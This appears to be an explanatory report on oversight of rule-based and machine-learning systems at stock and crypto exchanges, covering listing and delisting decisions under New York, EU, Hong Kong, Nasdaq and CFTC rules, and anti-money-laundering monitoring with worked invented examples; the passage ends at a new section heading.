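# Oversight of machine-learning systems that decide listings and flag transactions at financial exchanges

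## What exchanges automate and who supervises them

An exchange is a venue where buyers and sellers trade assets. In this report, the term includes stock exchanges such as Nasdaq, derivatives exchanges (for futures and options), and crypto trading platforms such as Coinbase. Besides running the market, an exchange decides which assets people may trade there, checks its customers' payments for signs of financial crime, and monitors orders and trades for abuse.

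A busy exchange handles far more orders and transfers than its staff could read, so exchanges have long used software for the first review. For decades that software mainly applied fixed rules. Exchanges now also use machine learning, in which a program derives its criteria from data instead of following criteria that a person wrote. Many of an exchange's legal duties are older than these models and apply whichever tool it uses.

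### Three gatekeeping tasks

Listing is the decision to admit an asset to trading, and delisting is the decision to remove it. A company seeking to list its shares on a stock exchange, or a project seeking to list its token on a crypto exchange, submits documents that the exchange checks against its listing rules. If the exchange wrongly rejects a sound issuer, the issuer loses access to buyers and the exchange loses fees. A mistaken delisting does more harm, because people who already hold the asset can no longer sell it there. If the exchange admits a fraudulent or worthless asset, the public sees it offered under the exchange's name, and buyers bear most of the loss.

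Transaction monitoring means checking customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion. When the monitoring system raises an alert, an analyst investigates, and if the suspicion holds up, the firm sends the authorities a suspicious transaction report (STR), known in the United States as a suspicious activity report. People reach a stock exchange through brokers, so brokers and banks hold the customer accounts and do most of the monitoring. A crypto exchange usually opens accounts for the public itself, so it must do the monitoring itself. A false alarm can delay an innocent customer's withdrawal for days, and the firm often cannot explain why, because the law forbids it to tip off a suspect. If monitoring misses criminal money, the victims of the original crime may lose their chance of getting it back, and the exchange risks a penalty.

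Market surveillance checks orders and trades for insider dealing or manipulation. A false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time, and the trader may never hear of it. It becomes serious if it passes review and is sent to the regulator as a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR), the form that European and UK law prescribe. When surveillance misses manipulation, everyone who traded at the manipulated price has got a slightly worse price than they should have, and few of them will notice.

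In all three tasks the exchange learns of its false alarms much sooner than of its misses. Analysts close false alerts every day, but a miss comes to light only if the police, a regulator or a journalist finds it. A reduction in false alarms is therefore an attractive selling point. At an undated industry roundtable, which Thought Networks' *The future of market integrity and surveillance* summarises, firms complained that vendors of surveillance software can overestimate the reduction, with some suggesting cuts of 70–80%. Even an accurate figure of that size would not show how much the system misses, because a system can reduce false alarms just by raising fewer alerts of any kind.

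### Four kinds of system

A scenario is a fixed rule that raises an alert when a transaction meets its conditions. A crypto exchange might write one that is triggered whenever an account receives deposits from more than twenty senders in a day and pays out nearly all of the money within the hour. Anyone who reads the rule can see why it raised an alert, but a launderer who works out the threshold can avoid the alert by using only nineteen senders.

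A supervised model learns from past cases that people have labelled. The same crypto exchange could take several years of alerts, each marked "reported" or "closed" by an analyst, and train a model to estimate how likely a new alert is to end in a report. The model's output, a number or category, is called a risk score. The score can mislead because the labels record what analysts concluded, which may differ from what the customers were doing. If the analysts kept overlooking one type of laundering, the model will tend to score it low.

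Developers fit an anomaly detector to ordinary behaviour, without labelled examples, and it flags departures from that behaviour. A stock exchange can use one to pick out a trader who suddenly places and cancels orders at fifty times the usual rate just before the close. It can catch new forms of manipulation, but plenty of unusual trading is lawful.

*The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), by the French market regulator AMF, describes how one market infrastructure (the report's term for trading platforms and securities depositories) uses a language model, which processes and produces text, to detect market abuse. The model cross-references internal data with outside sources, raises alerts and writes an analysis of each one for the surveillance team. Experts check and adjust the alerts before anyone acts, partly because the text may contain hallucinations, which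 are fluent statements with no basis in fact.

Exchanges combine these techniques. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the world body of market regulators, IOSCO members said that brokers still run rule-based surveillance. Some members thought machine learning could detect more, because markets are complex and manipulators keep changing their methods, but they gave no measured detection rates. The report also says that older models usually give the same output each time they receive the same input, while many newer ones, including language models, can give a range of outputs, a difference that matters to anyone who later has to audit a system.

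### From sorting cases to deciding them

How much a system decides is separate from how it works. At the lowest level of automation, it sorts cases, for instance by putting the highest-scoring alerts at the top of an analyst's queue. At the next level, it recommends an outcome, such as "close" or "escalate", and a person chooses. Above that, it decides unless a person objects. For example, it might close low-scoring alerts after two days if no analyst has reopened them. At the highest level, it decides alone. The simplest technology often operates at this level. A fixed rule can block every withdrawal to a wallet on a sanctions list without machine learning or human approval, while an advanced language model may only draft notes.

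Sorting can amount to a decision. If a model ranks a thousand alerts and the team has time to review only three hundred, the model has in effect closed the other seven hundred, although officially it only advises. To place a system on this scale, a supervisor has to ask what happens to the cases that nobody opens.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, puts its members' surveillance tools at the lower end. WFE (2026) told the Financial Stability Board in July that machine learning helps identify anomalous trading and prioritise alerts for human review. It also said that responsibility should stay with authorised people or governing bodies, however much AI supports the decision. This is the industry's account of itself to an international standard-setter, and it gives no figures.

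Surveys of the wider financial sector also show little full autonomy. The most recent is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator. It covered AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to act. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or approving customer outcomes.

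The two authorities' 2024 survey counted uses of AI rather than firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, and roughly 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. Neither survey covers fixed rules, so both leave out much of the automatic blocking that an exchange does every day.

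### How widely exchanges use such models

No regulator has published how many exchanges use machine learning for each gatekeeping task. The available figures measure different things, and most combine exchanges with other firms.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO | May–June 2024 | 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies | 53% saw or soon expected AI in surveillance and fraud detection, 50% in money-laundering checks |
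| ESMA | Third quarter of 2025 | 728 EU firms | 45% had no AI in use or development |
| AMF | Published February 2026 | 4 French market infrastructures | All used AI or planned to within 12 months |
| Bank of England and FCA | Published October 2026 | 196 UK financial firms | 86% used AI |

The IOSCO percentages give the share of authorities that had seen or soon expected such a use by at least one firm in their jurisdiction. For exchanges and other infrastructures, the authorities most often named transaction processing (40%), which is not a gatekeeping task.

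The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published its survey results in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). Firm size explains much of the gap between its 45% figure and the higher French and British ones. A third of ESMA's respondents had ten employees or fewer, and 65% of those firms reported no uses. Among firms with more than 250 staff, 96% used AI or planned to, and a large exchange group is more like these firms. ESMA also found that people were "out of the loop" in 5% of the uses that firms described. Chmiel (2026) points out in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* that the survey was voluntary and asked each firm for at most three principal uses. An exchange could therefore easily have left out its surveillance model.

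The most direct evidence about exchanges comes from very few respondents. The four French infrastructures reported 24 AI uses in production and 21 in development to the AMF, mostly for internal tasks such as summarising documents, with some for surveillance and for spotting anomalies in transaction flows. WFE says its members most commonly use AI in market surveillance, listing and issuer services, and trading operations. On listing, it says only that "some exchanges" are exploring tools that analyse documents and review disclosures, which suggests that machine learning has gone further in surveillance than in the admission of assets.

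### Who supervises

The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, holds in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that market participants in general remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. The authority an exchange answers to depends on the task and the country.

Market regulators oversee listing and surveillance. In the United States these are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for securities and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for derivatives. National bodies such as the AMF do most of the daily supervision in the EU, and the FCA does it in the UK. Anti-money-laundering supervisors oversee transaction monitoring. In the United States this is the job of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which relies on other agencies for many of its examinations. The FCA also supervises British crypto firms for this purpose. EU countries have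 their own supervisors, and a new EU authority, AMLA, will directly supervise a small number of high-risk firms from 2028. A crypto exchange can therefore have one supervisor for market manipulation and another for money laundering.

Supervisors have begun to adapt their methods to AI. In May 2026 IOSCO issued a toolkit for its members that covers AI from older machine learning to agents, though Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that it is not binding. The AMF uses several machine-learning techniques of its own to look for insider dealing and manipulation, and these may catch what an exchange's system missed. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies now also use AI to monitor exposures and communications.

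Exchanges do some of the supervising themselves. American law treats a stock exchange as a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its members, monitors their conduct and punishes breaches, while the SEC oversees it. The argument for this arrangement is that the exchange has the data and expertise and the industry pays for the supervision, but the exchange also has a conflict of interest because it polices the firms whose trading earns it money.

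One machine-learning system has gone through this process in public. Nasdaq offers an order type that makes each order wait briefly before it can trade. The wait was a fixed ten milliseconds for some years, but Nasdaq then built a model that resets it for each security every thirty seconds. The model uses more than 140 data points and reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour according to the results of its earlier actions. Because an order type is part of the exchange's rules, Nasdaq had to file a rule change, with a technical paper attached, and the SEC approved it in September 2023, as IOSCO recounts. A model that ranks surveillance alerts does not ordinarily appear in the rulebook, so the public seldom sees comparable detail about the systems that decide listings and flag transactions.

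### Crypto exchanges and their conflict of interest

In the stock market, separate firms do separate jobs. A broker takes the customer's order, the exchange matches it, a clearing house and a depository complete the trade, and a custodian holds the shares. Many crypto exchanges do nearly all of this themselves, which removes outside firms that might have noticed a problem. These exchanges developed without a network of brokers, so the public came to them directly, and many customers preferred to let the exchange hold the cryptographic keys that control their coins. Combining the jobs also makes settlement fast and cheap, because an exchange that already holds both sides' assets can settle a trade by changing two entries in its own books, without a blockchain transaction.

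The exchange also earns a fee on every trade in an asset it has listed. Some exchanges charge projects for listing, and some own the tokens in question or have issued them. A popular but doubtful token brings in money from the first day, while any losses come later and fall mainly on customers. Stock exchanges also charge issuers and traders, but a company selling shares to the public normally has to submit its disclosure documents to a regulator, whereas many tokens have reached crypto exchanges without any such check. Exchanges have similar incentives to be lenient in the other two tasks. The customer behind an alert may be one of the exchange's most profitable, and wash trading, in which someone trades with himself, inflates the volumes that an exchange advertises.

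Automation does not remove the exchange's conflict of interest, because the exchange chooses the score at which an asset fails. If it trains a screening model on its own past approvals, the model will also reproduce any leniency in them. The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, bars the operator of a trading platform from dealing on that platform for its own account and requires it to manage and disclose its conflicts of interest. But MiCA still allows one company to hold customers' assets, run the market and collect fees on the tokens it admits.

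## How assets are screened and who must approve a listing

Software can do much of the asset screening, because most of the evidence exists as text, code or transaction records. Listing rules focus on who makes the final decision, and they differ widely. New York requires a board or committee to decide on every coin an exchange self-certifies. EU law lets the exchange design its own approval process, and an American derivatives exchange can list a new contract one business day after self-certifying it.

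### From code and filings to a score

A company applying to list on a stock exchange supplies audited accounts, a prospectus and the names of its directors and large shareholders. A program can extract the figures and compare them with the exchange's numerical standards, and a language model can search the text for warnings, such as an auditor's doubt that the company will survive the year. A token project may supply far fewer documents. But most blockchains are public, so the exchange can read the contract code that controls the token, see which wallets hold the token, measure how easily people can buy and sell it, and trace its links to wallets that investigators associate with crime.

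Suppose an exchange in New York is considering an invented token called Tern. The exchange's scanner first compares the contract code with a library of functions from earlier tokens. Most of the code matches standard functions, but a fixed rule flags one that lets the developers create new coins. A machine-learning model could instead estimate how closely the whole contract resembles those of known frauds. It might catch a trick that no rule covers, but it would give the analyst less guidance on where to look. Neither method can establish why the function is there. Many honest projects have one, and the analyst finds that Tern's works only if three of five named developers sign.

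The scanner then checks whether a few people hold enough coins to crash the price. Tern's ten largest wallets hold 62% of the coins in circulation, but one of them, with 25%, belongs to another exchange, which keeps coins there for thousands of customers. The other nine hold 37%. The scanner also estimates that a sale of $50,000 would push the price down by 6%. A blockchain-analysis firm links about 2% of Tern's transfers to wallets with high risk scores.

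The exchange rates each risk from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. Tern gets 40 for its code (weight 30%), 60 for concentration (25%), 50 for liquidity (25%) and 20 for illicit links (20%), so its score is 12 + 15 + 12.5 + 4 = 43.5. The exchange drops any token that scores above 50 and passes the rest, including Tern, to an analyst, who checks the flags and writes a recommendation. If nobody had labelled the other exchange's wallet, the concentration rating might have been 90, which would have raised Tern's score to 51 and stopped the listing.

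An average can also hide a serious problem. A token with perfect ratings on the first three criteria and the worst possible rating for illicit links would score only 20, much better than Tern. An exchange that uses a score therefore also needs some rules that bar a token regardless of its score.

In this example people chose the weights. The exchange could instead train a supervised model on its past listings, but it would have few examples, since even a large exchange has listed only hundreds of tokens. It would also have to decide whether a bad listing means a fraud, a price collapse, or perhaps any token it later removed. And the examples would include only tokens it had admitted. The exchange never learns how rejected tokens would have fared with its customers, so the model would get no evidence about wrong rejections.

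### What exchanges disclose

Nasdaq uses AI to sort company filings so that staff reach the important documents sooner, but staff still make the listing decision. Hong Kong's stock exchange has said that it uses AI to help review the annual reports of companies that are already listed. Engineers at Coinbase, a crypto exchange, have described an in-house scanner called Solidify, which is closer to a fixed rule than to machine learning. It matches the functions in a token's contract against a library of known functions and leaves unfamiliar code to a person.

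There is no public evidence that any exchange lets a machine-learning model admit or refuse an asset without a person's approval. However, exchanges seldom publish their internal listing procedures, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that none does. Listing announcements do not disclose any tokens that a model removed from the queue, and the projects behind those tokens may never have been told they were considered.

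### New York's committee rule

New York has unusually detailed rules on who must approve a coin. The state requires a licence, the BitLicense, for crypto business with its residents, and its Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises licence holders and a group of crypto trust companies. The department first issued guidance on listing coins in June 2020. New guidance replaced it entirely on 15 November 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *New York Tightens Its Already Strict Rules for Crypto Listings* (2023). The firm adds that few companies had applied for the licence and fewer had obtained one, and that commentators had long blamed the regime for stifling innovation.

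CryptoSlate's *NYDFS Coin Listing Guidance* lists three ways a supervised exchange can add a coin. The exchange can pick one from the department's Greenlist, ask the department to approve a specific coin, or certify a coin itself under a listing policy that the department has approved. According to Jenner & Block's *NYDFS Issues Key New Guidance As It Marks Two Year Milestone*, the department cut the Greenlist in 2023 to bitcoin, ether and a few stablecoins (coins meant to hold a steady value) that it oversees directly. Self-certification requires written notice to the department but no approval of the individual coin, and most of the guidance sets conditions for it.

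Barnes & Thornburg's *New York DFS Guidance vs. Proposed Guidance Regarding Listing of Virtual Currencies* (2023) sets out those conditions and marks the changes between the draft and the final text. The board of directors, or a committee to which it has formally delegated the job, must approve or disapprove each new coin and be independent of the people who make the initial recommendation. It must also review the listing policy at least once a year and decide whether to re-approve it. The exchange must keep minutes of every meeting that discusses a coin, and all documents read or produced by those deciding or recommending, and show them to the department on request. Staff must re-evaluate every listed coin at least once a year, and independent testing should cover the listing process.

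The guidance has no provisions specific to machine learning, but several of its general provisions would apply to a model. If the staff who recommend coins rely on a model's score, the report containing the score belongs in the file. The guidance does not expressly require the exchange to keep the model version or the data that produced the score, and without them an examiner might be unable to reproduce it. The committee's independence also becomes harder to define if it sets the model's threshold, because it then influences the recommendation it is supposed to judge independently.

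Research on past listings gives some support for separating recommendations from decisions. *Cryptocurrency Exchange Listings*, by Li, Luo and colleagues, compared Coinbase with Binance, which is larger and less tightly regulated. Both exchanges tended to list coins whose programmers were more active on GitHub, where developers publish code. But among the coins Binance listed, those backed by its own venture-capital arm tended to have weaker fundamentals, a pattern that did not appear at Coinbase. The researchers also built an index of regulation for 80 exchanges and found that coins gained more just after listing on the more regulated ones. They accept that this could reflect greater investor trust as well as better screening. Coinbase and Binance also differ in many ways besides regulation, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect, and the study did not examine what tools either exchange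 used to choose coins.

### One token through New York's tests

Before the committee can weigh Tern on its merits, the exchange has to check whether it may certify the token at all. New York bars self-certification of any coin designed or substantially used to get around the law, and of any coin with features designed to hide who is behind a transaction. Five further bars apply to coins on offer to retail customers, unless the coin is on the Greenlist:

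- stablecoins, and coins meant to serve as collateral for a stablecoin that is off the Greenlist;
- coins that a trading platform has issued, or that someone has issued on its behalf;
- coins of a blockchain that may be too centralised, for example because one party controls more than 51% of the computing power that secures it;
- bridged coins, which circulate on a blockchain other than the one where their creator issued them;
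- coins whose circulating supply is less than 35% of total supply.

Tern runs on Ethereum, whose own coin is on the Greenlist. It is not a stablecoin, and no exchange issued it. The exchange must exclude the copies of Tern on a second blockchain because they are bridged.

The remaining test is supply. One billion Tern exist. The developers hold 250 million and early investors 150 million, all under agreements not to sell yet, and the project keeps 300 million in reserve. The other 300 million are available to the public. New York counts only coins that people can buy as circulating, which excludes reserves and coins under a sale restriction, so Tern's figure is 30% and it fails. A scanner that relied on a website counting the reserve as circulating would have reported 60% and let the token through. A program can apply the rule with simple division and no machine learning, but only if someone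 has matched the data to the legal definition.

Under New York's rule, an exchange also may not certify a coin for retail customers if, after all reasonable efforts, it cannot establish whether the coin has one of the five features. A scanner result of "no data" is therefore a reason to stop certification. Programmers often replace a missing value with zero or an average, but either choice would defeat the rule by letting a coin pass without the required information.

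The exchange can still ask the department for written approval, with a risk assessment and a specific business case, or offer Tern only to institutions. It can also wait, because if the investors' agreements free 60 million coins in the spring, circulating supply will rise to 360 million, or 36%, and the bar will no longer apply. The committee then has to consider the full risk assessment, which covers technology, operations, cybersecurity, the market, illicit finance, law, reputation and regulation, as well as conflicts of interest and the treatment of customers. A scanner can measure some of these, but someone has to investigate the people involved to judge others, such as whether a reputable entity issued the coin for a legitimate purpose.

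### Whether a model may reject a coin first

The token Tern scored 43.5, so it went to an analyst. If it had scored 51, the exchange's policy would have dropped it before any committee member heard of it, and it is debatable whether New York allows that.

The argument against it relies on the wording of the guidance, which gives the committee the power to approve or disapprove "each new coin" and requires the exchange to keep the documents behind either kind of recommendation. If a model rejects Tern, the committee has made no decision and there may be nothing in the file. The model could then exclude a whole class of projects without any director noticing.

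On the other side, no committee can vote on every coin, and staff have always chosen which ones to bring to it. The guidance is also mainly meant to protect customers and the exchange's soundness, and a coin that is never listed endangers neither, even if its developers have a grievance. Where the model only applies a disqualifying rule, such as the 35% test, the exchange could not have certified a coin that failed it anyway.

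Whether a model may reject a coin without the committee probably depends on how far the coin has got in the review. An exchange can use a filter to decide which coins to consider if the board has approved the filter as part of the listing policy, because the policy has to cover every step of review. Once staff have opened a file on a coin, a rejection looks like the disapproval that the guidance reserves for the committee. An exchange could avoid most of the difficulty by regularly giving the committee a list of the coins the model dropped, with the reasons, and letting it bring any of them back for review. Whether the members would read the list carefully depends on how people treat a machine's recommendation.

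### Listing rules elsewhere

The EU's MiCA leaves more to the exchange. Article 76 requires a trading platform to publish its operating rules, including how it approves new assets and any types it excludes. Before admitting a token, the platform must check that it complies with those rules and assess whether it is suitable. The assessment must cover how reliable the technology is and whether the token may be linked to illicit or fraudulent activity, taking into account the record and reputation of the issuer and its developers. If MiCA requires a white paper (a prescribed disclosure document) for a token, the platform cannot admit the token without one. It must also exclude tokens with a built-in anonymising function unless it can identify the holders and their transaction history.

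Article 76 contains no supply threshold and does not require a board to vote on each token. An EU exchange could admit Tern at 30%, and could rely more on a model in deciding than a New York exchange could. It would still have to show that it had assessed the developers' record, which a scan of the contract code does not cover.

Hong Kong's rules, like New York's, require particular people to decide. Under the Securities and Futures Commission's 2023 guidelines, a licensed platform must set up a token admission and review committee that includes senior managers from the business, compliance, risk and technology functions. The committee makes the final decision to admit, suspend or withdraw a token. To be offered to retail customers, a token must also appear in at least two recognised indices from different providers, which serves as a test of its size and acceptance. Tern, whose price can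 move by 6% on a $50,000 sale, would almost certainly fail. The index test is easy to automate, and it leaves part of the judgement to the index companies.

American stock exchanges combine numerical standards with discretion. Nasdaq sets minimum figures for measures such as share price, number of shareholders and the value of publicly held shares, all of which a fixed rule can check. But its rules also allow it to refuse a company that meets every figure if it thinks listing the company would be inadvisable. At the end of 2025 it added a specific power to refuse companies whose shares look easy to manipulate. Its staff can consider, among other things, whether few shares will be available for public trading, whether American investors would have legal remedies in the company's home country, and whether the company's advisers worked on earlier listings that ended in suspicious trading. A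 machine-learning model trained on Nasdaq's many past listings could be good at spotting combinations of these factors. It could also learn to penalise every small company from one country, including honest ones, so a person would need to examine the facts about each company.

Derivatives exchanges list contracts rather than assets, and in the United States they can do so without prior approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Under Part 40 of the CFTC's rules, an exchange files a contract's terms, certifies that the contract complies with the law, and may begin trading it on the next business day. The CFTC can stay the listing while it pursues the exchange for false certification. The law forbids contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, but because trading can start so quickly, screening depends largely on the exchange's own analysis. Law360's *CFTC Warns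 Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that in September 2026 the agency warned operators about contracts on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event. One person can deliberately determine the outcome of such a contract, and the agency expects platforms to address that risk before listing it.

| Rules | Who decides | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 guidance | Board or its committee, for each self-certified coin | Broad risk assessment; no barred feature for retail sale |
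| EU, MiCA Article 76 | The exchange, under its published rules | Suitability, and a white paper where required |
| Hong Kong, 2023 guidelines | A committee of senior managers | Due diligence; two indices for retail sale |
| Nasdaq's listing rules | Exchange staff, subject to appeal | Numerical standards and discretion to refuse |
| CFTC, Part 40 | The exchange, by certification | Legal compliance, including resistance to manipulation |

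None of these rules sets separate conditions for machine learning in listing decisions.

### American federal rules in late 2026

New York's guidance matters more than a state rule normally would because the United States still has no general federal law on which crypto assets an exchange may list. From July 2028, a narrower federal law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, will bar exchanges from offering Americans most stablecoins from unauthorised issuers.

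The broader bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), was meant to set a framework for the whole industry. It failed in the Senate on 15 September, when a vote on whether to begin considering it went 49 to 50, short of the sixty votes needed (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Senators therefore never voted on its provisions against manipulation, and the bill was still stalled in November (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026).

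The CFTC has gone ahead using its existing powers. These are limited in the spot market, where people buy an asset for immediate delivery. Willkie's *CFTC's Spot Trading Crypto Initiative and Request for Comment* (2025) explains that the agency can pursue fraud and manipulation there but regulates retail trading fully only when it involves borrowed money. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Announces Latest Crypto Sprint Initiative* (2025), the agency asked in August 2025 how exchanges might list spot crypto contracts under provisions including Part 40.

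In October 2026 the CFTC published a larger plan. Lang and Shakil (2026), in *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*, describe a new category of "crypto asset market" for exchanges that offer retail customers leverage, meaning trading with borrowed money. An exchange that opted in would follow one set of federal rules instead of relying mainly on state licences, and would need controls against manipulation and proof that it holds its customers' assets. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) notes that the document is an advance notice, with a detailed framework but no draft rules. Under the agency's theory, an exchange that merely offers leverage could come under federal rules even for a customer who declines it and pays in full, unless the customer receives actual delivery of the coins within 28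 days.

*CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that comments on the plan are open until 14 December. If the plan leads to rules modelled on Part 40, a federally registered exchange could certify a crypto contract without the committee vote that New York requires. The final rules would have to specify how much of New York's regime would still apply to such an exchange.

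On 18 August 2026, the SEC proposed rules for token sales that would give issuers two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour from classification as a security (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). One exemption would cover up to $5 million over four years, and the other up to $75 million in twelve months (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan*). The proposal would also override state authority and support trading after the initial sale (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*). In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures, warning of loopholes and weaker investor protection (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). If the SEC adopts its proposal, exchanges may have more tokens with some standard disclosure to choose from,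 but they will still have to decide which ones to list.

### Allow list or block list

An exchange with an allow list offers only the assets it has approved, while one with a block list offers everything except those it has rejected. In January 2025 Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, proposed moving his exchange from an allow list to a block list. According to Baird's *Coinbase CEO calls for token listing overhaul*, he reasoned that people were creating about a million tokens a week and that "evaluating each one by one is no longer feasible". Armstrong wanted to rely more on customer reviews and automated scans of blockchain data, and he said that regulators would also have to give up the idea of approving each token.

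Armstrong's arithmetic is sound as far as it goes. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of a million tokens, the work would take about 167,000 hours a week, or more than 4,000 full-time staff. Delay also does harm. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, complained that Coinbase had been reviewing its token, TRX, for seven years, although it was among the ten largest. Customers who cannot buy a token on a supervised exchange may buy it somewhere with no screening. Individual approval does not guarantee quality either. A week before Armstrong's proposal, Coinbase had listed the TRUMP and MELANIA tokens under an "experimental" label, and critics called them opportunistic grifts. A contract scan would not have detected the risk that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned about, which was that people could use tokens tied to politicians to fund them covertly.

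An exchange only has to evaluate the tokens that customers want to trade and that somebody is prepared to vouch for. These are far fewer than the total, because programs can create a token in seconds and many tokens have no users and no prospect of any.

An allow list keeps out a token that nobody has understood, whereas a block list lets it in. Suppose that 100,000 of the million new tokens each week are frauds and that a scan catches 99% of them. The exchange would still admit 1,000 fraudulent tokens every week. If the scan also wrongly blocked 1% of the other 900,000, it would reject 9,000 harmless tokens, whose developers would want an explanation. The real error rates could be much higher, because a new token has little history to scan, and fraudsters can write customer reviews themselves and keep altering the code until the token passes.

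Laws in several places rule out relying on a block list alone. New York requires a committee decision on each self-certified coin, and forbids retail certification when the exchange cannot establish the facts. MiCA requires an assessment before admission, and an exchange that relied only on a scan would have to argue that the scan assessed the developers' reputation. Exchanges have more freedom in the rest of the United States. In 2025 Coinbase began letting American customers outside New York use its app to trade far more tokens on decentralised exchanges, where blockchain programs match buyers with sellers and anyone can offer a token. This gives customers much of what Armstrong wanted, while Coinbase keeps a reviewed list for its own exchange.

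For a supervised exchange, scans are more defensible as a first filter than as the whole process. They can remove obvious copies and frauds with little effort, leaving people time for the difficult cases. Software still makes most of the rejections, so someone should regularly check a sample of the rejected tokens by hand.

### Delisting and the right to appeal

An exchange has to keep screening an asset after listing it. When a model flags a token as failing, more customers buy it if the exchange reacts too slowly, but reacting too fast may itself trigger a collapse.

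New York requires every supervised firm to have a separate delisting policy, which the department must approve. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the policy must state who may start a delisting and what thresholds can prompt one, and the board or its committee must give final approval. Suppose the scanner detects, a year after Tern is listed, that one wallet now has sole power to create new coins. The scanner can alert staff at once, and the change may trigger the delisting process under the policy, but the guidance does not allow the scanner to delist Tern by itself.

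The exchange must then tell the department at least ten business days before it tells customers, and try to give customers at least thirty days' written notice, with its reasons and instructions for selling or moving their coins. Before customers are told, insiders know of an announcement that will probably lower the price, so the exchange must keep a record of the coins that committee members and other influential staff own, and use it to keep those with a conflict out of the decision. In an emergency outside its control, the exchange can act sooner if it gives as much notice as it can. For example, if the wallet's owner had already begun to create millions of coins, waiting the full period of about six weeks would give him more time to sell them.

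These protections are for customers. The guidance does not require the exchange to notify the token's developers or hear their side, and it gives them no appeal. Article 76 of MiCA gives them no appeal either, although it requires the platform to publish the conditions a token must meet to remain tradable. A project that Coinbase declines or keeps waiting can complain in public, as Sun did, but has no tribunal to appeal to.

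Listed companies are much better protected. A company fails Nasdaq's minimum price standard when its closing bid price stays below $1 for thirty business days in a row, and it normally gets 180 days to recover. A computer can detect this breach with certainty, but a company facing delisting can still ask for a hearing before a panel of people who do not work for Nasdaq. The request usually keeps the shares trading until the panel decides. The company can then appeal to Nasdaq's Listing and Hearing Review Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. A company that Nasdaq refuses to list can appeal in the same way.

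This appeal process limits how much Nasdaq's staff could rely on a model. When a company appeals to the SEC, the commission has to consider whether the grounds for the decision exist in fact, whether the exchange followed its own rules, and whether it applied them consistently with the purposes of securities law. A high risk score might justify investigating a company. But to defend a refusal, the staff would need to prove the facts behind the score, such as an adviser's part in an earlier manipulation, and the company could dispute them.

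## Money-laundering monitoring and risk scores

An asset that passed every listing test can still be the proceeds of theft, so an exchange also has to watch what its customers do with the assets it lists. Software reviews every transaction, and people see only the small share it flags.

### One withdrawal, from request to report

Suppose an exchange customer called Marek receives 1 bitcoin from a wallet outside the exchange. An hour later, he asks to withdraw 0.95 bitcoin to an address he has never used.

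The exchange already has a customer risk score for Marek, which it set when he opened his account and updates when facts about him change. In this invented example, the exchange adds up points under fixed rules. Marek gets 10 points because his account is less than a year old, 15 because he runs a market stall and handles a lot of cash, and 15 because he funds his account mainly with crypto. His total of 40 puts him in the medium band. The score determines how closely the exchange watches him, including how large a payment must be to raise an alert, but it is not evidence that he has done anything wrong.

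The software then requests from a blockchain-analysis company a wallet risk score for each outside address. The company has no information about the destination, but it reports that the wallet behind Marek's deposit has received money from a darknet market, a hidden website that sells drugs and other illegal goods.

The monitoring system then applies scenarios, which are rules for raising alerts. One might raise an alert if at least 25% of a deposit traces to a darknet market and the customer tries to withdraw most of it within a day. Real scenarios can be similar. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes the system that monitored customers of Coinbase's Irish subsidiary, Coinbase Europe, as a set of 21 such rules. Five compared blockchain addresses with lists of suspect addresses and were meant to raise an alert on any direct or indirect contact.

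If the scenario raises an alert, a supervised model can estimate how likely the alert is to end in a report. Marek's alert scores 0.31, high enough to put it near the top of the queue. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin transfer, so the exchange must decide whether to hold the withdrawal while someone reviews it. A model can also raise alerts for patterns that no scenario covers.

An analyst asks Marek where the bitcoin came from. He says he sold a motorcycle, and sends the advertisement and his messages with the buyer. The analyst closes the alert and records why if she believes him, or escalates it if she has doubts. At Coinbase Europe, if the first reviewer could not rule out suspicion, the alert moved up through several stages of review, mostly run by other companies in the group. Coinbase Europe made the final assessment and sent any suspicious transaction report to the tax authority and to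 Ireland's financial intelligence unit, which is part of the police.

The result, "closed" or "reported", may later become a training example for the model.

### Grouping addresses into wallets

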